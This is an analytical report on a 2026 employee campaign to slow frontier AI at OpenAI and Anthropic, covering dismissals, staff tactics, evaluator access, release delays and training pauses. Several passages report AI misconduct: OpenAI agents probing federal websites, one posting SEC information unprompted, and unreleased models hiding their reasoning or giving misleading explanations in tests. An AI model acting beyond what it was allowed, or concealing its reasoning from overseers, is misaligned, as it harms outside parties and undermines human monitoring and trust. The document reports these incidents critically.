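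OpenAI says in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence does not settle who is right, because a company would reveal little about an alleged leak whether it was protecting real secrets or getting rid of critics. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that the remaining employees face the same uncertainty when they decide whether to raise concerns. The dismissals may therefore have discouraged them from doing so even if OpenAI's account is true.

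### Quit, stay, refuse or organise?

Coxon's resignation revived an argument among employees about what someone who thinks their company is endangering the world should do.

The best case for quitting is that outsiders can easily understand and check it. Coxon gave up a well-paid job and valuable shares, and his post had more than 115 million views within days. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employee who stays is resisting or has got used to the work. People who leave can also start watchdog groups or advise governments.

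But quitting gives up inside knowledge and leaves a vacancy for someone less worried. One departure barely slows a large company, so nearly all of the effect has to come from publicity, which is unreliable. Jon Benton left Anthropic shortly before Coxon with a similar warning about neglected safety work, but his warning set off nothing comparable. David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety team in late September, wrote an article for The Atlantic criticising the company's "unimpeded optimism", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

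People who favour staying reply that only insiders can study the most capable models before release, and that someone inside has to notice when a company breaks a promise. METR's investigators needed Korbak's help to understand the breach. Hubinger and Marks made Coxon's warning much more credible because they were current Anthropic employees rather than former ones with a grievance.

Much of the safety work done by employees who stay also makes a model easier to sell. Respected safety researchers can give a company a better reputation than it deserves, and years of working with enthusiastic colleagues may change what those researchers regard as reckless. An employee who intends to leave if things get bad enough can keep changing what counts as bad enough. Still, Korbak's work with METR shows that an insider can do useful work that would be hard to do from outside.

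Some people recommend a compromise in which employees stay but openly refuse harmful work. They keep their income and access to colleagues, and managers must either negotiate or publicly dismiss someone for following their conscience. Refusing a particular task, such as building a model whose reasoning people cannot read, also gives colleagues a clear example to follow.

But managers can respond more quietly by giving the task to somebody else, moving the objector to an unimportant job, or waiting for an unrelated mistake that justifies a dismissal. Many tasks are also hard to classify as safety or capabilities work, because a better training method can make a model both safer and more capable. US labour law also gives partial refusals little protection. Open refusal probably works best when several people refuse the same clearly defined task, which is close to organising.

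Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. It began as a small side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers hold their companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin told people who were thinking of leaving to also ask how they could use their "leverage in staying".

The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the most detailed case for organising. It argues that skilled researchers are so scarce that a company would rather negotiate with a dozen of its best than lose them. It also argues that staff at rival companies could make agreements that would be legally risky for their executives to make. In its example, OpenAI's managers want to use a design in which a model does more of its thinking before it writes anything down, which makes the model harder to monitor. They fear that Anthropic will otherwise use the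 design first. OpenAI's staff could then refuse to build it, and Anthropic's staff could promise to strike if their own company tried to build it.

The blog concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build such a model, and that a strike of this kind might be on the border of legality. It argues that legal protection matters little because the companies could hardly do without their researchers. OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety researchers at once, which is some evidence against this, though three people are much easier to replace than several dozen. The companies may also be more willing to lose safety researchers than the people who train their models.

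Organising seems the most promising way to withhold enough labour to matter, but it is the least tested, and no strike over the pace of AI is known to have happened in 2026. Leaving, staying and organising can also support one another. Coxon drew attention by leaving, colleagues who stayed confirmed what he said, and an organised group might have made a specific demand while the attention lasted.

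### What outside evaluators gained

The clearest change after September was in outsiders' access to the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, though it can also ask them to delay publication.

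Employees probably deserve some of the credit for evaluators' increased access to AI companies. The three dismissed researchers published a letter on 8 October urging OpenAI to keep its promise to give evaluators access. The company replied the next day that it was already finalising the contracts, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. But METR had already worked inside OpenAI that summer because of the Hugging Face breach, so the companies might have given evaluators more access even if their staff had said nothing.

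Having access also doesn't mean having the power to slow anything down. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop a company.

### Delayed releases

OpenAI delayed at least one important release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the model in September after internal tests, according to Reuters. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards for alignment. Jain had also signed "Pacing the Frontier", but her team's ordinary work gave OpenAI a reason to hold the model back. Employees whose approval a company needs before a release may have more influence than thousands of people who sign a petition.

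The delay was short, and the two companies whose staff had complained most loudly both released new models in November. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the middle of the month, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2. On 17 November, less than ten weeks after Amodei's essay, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in the world and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

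Even a long delay in releasing a model may not slow AI development, because the company can still use the model internally. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Such a model can also help build its successor. Customers then see slower progress while research inside the company continues as before.

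### Did training slow down?

OpenAI did stop some training. It halted development in July after the breach, and in August it said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026)). On 28 August, however, it began training a new model that it expected to be significantly more powerful than its best released model.

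OpenAI again paused training of its latest models in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. One had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company promised to resume only when it had better safeguards, and it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

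These pauses are the best evidence that anything slowed frontier AI in 2026, but they followed the incidents too closely for the staff's campaign to deserve most of the credit. The July pause came before most employees had spoken publicly. Staff may have made it harder for OpenAI to resume quickly, and some must have helped discover the problems. But even a company with no dissenters would have had good reason to stop and repair a system that was breaking into other people's computers.

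Anthropic also delayed pretraining a recent model, in this case with the stated aim of strengthening its security. Pressure from staff could also have contributed, but no public evidence connects the delay to Coxon or the July statement.

The US government caused other delays by restricting several advanced models in the two months before the July statement. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6. These restrictions slowed access to finished models. The employees' campaign came later, so it cannot have caused them.

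The companies developed AI faster than they had before. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled was for October, the month after Amodei called for a slowdown. Progress might have been faster still without the employees' protests, and Anthropic would have needed time to change its plans. But if the protests had caused a large slowdown by then, METR's staff should have had a good chance of seeing it. No comparable public measurement exists for OpenAI, but repeated pauses there make a slowdown of some weeks more plausible.

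### Investors, the White House and China

Anthropic had strong financial reasons to keep going. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that it agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026, with many of the commitments stretching years ahead. It could use some of those chips for safety research or to serve customers, but investors had mostly bet on better models. The company began trading on the stock market in mid-November. Amodei then promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe and to resist business and political pressure. Investors may soon test that promise, because Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*.

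The July signers had asked for the US government's help and got very little. In August the government set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. In September President Donald Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, which is at least related to the international effort the signers wanted. But he soon told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. Wright (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that Trump later dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX".

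Each company could have slowed down without Trump's permission, but no company could by itself keep its rivals from catching up, and Chinese companies were close enough for this to matter. Amodei thought the perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far companies in democracies could slow down. Pachocki proposed that the leading companies agree on a capability level beyond which they would need stronger proof of safety before continuing, but according to Inc. Russia, they had no binding agreement by late November.

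Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported on 24 November that unreleased models were becoming too hard to control. Some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations during tests. Some staff thought the companies could fix these problems, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that their leaders would put profits first.

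The Axios interviews show that some of the people with the closest view of the technology did not think the September promises had slowed it enough. They cannot show how many employees agreed, because the sources were anonymous and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".
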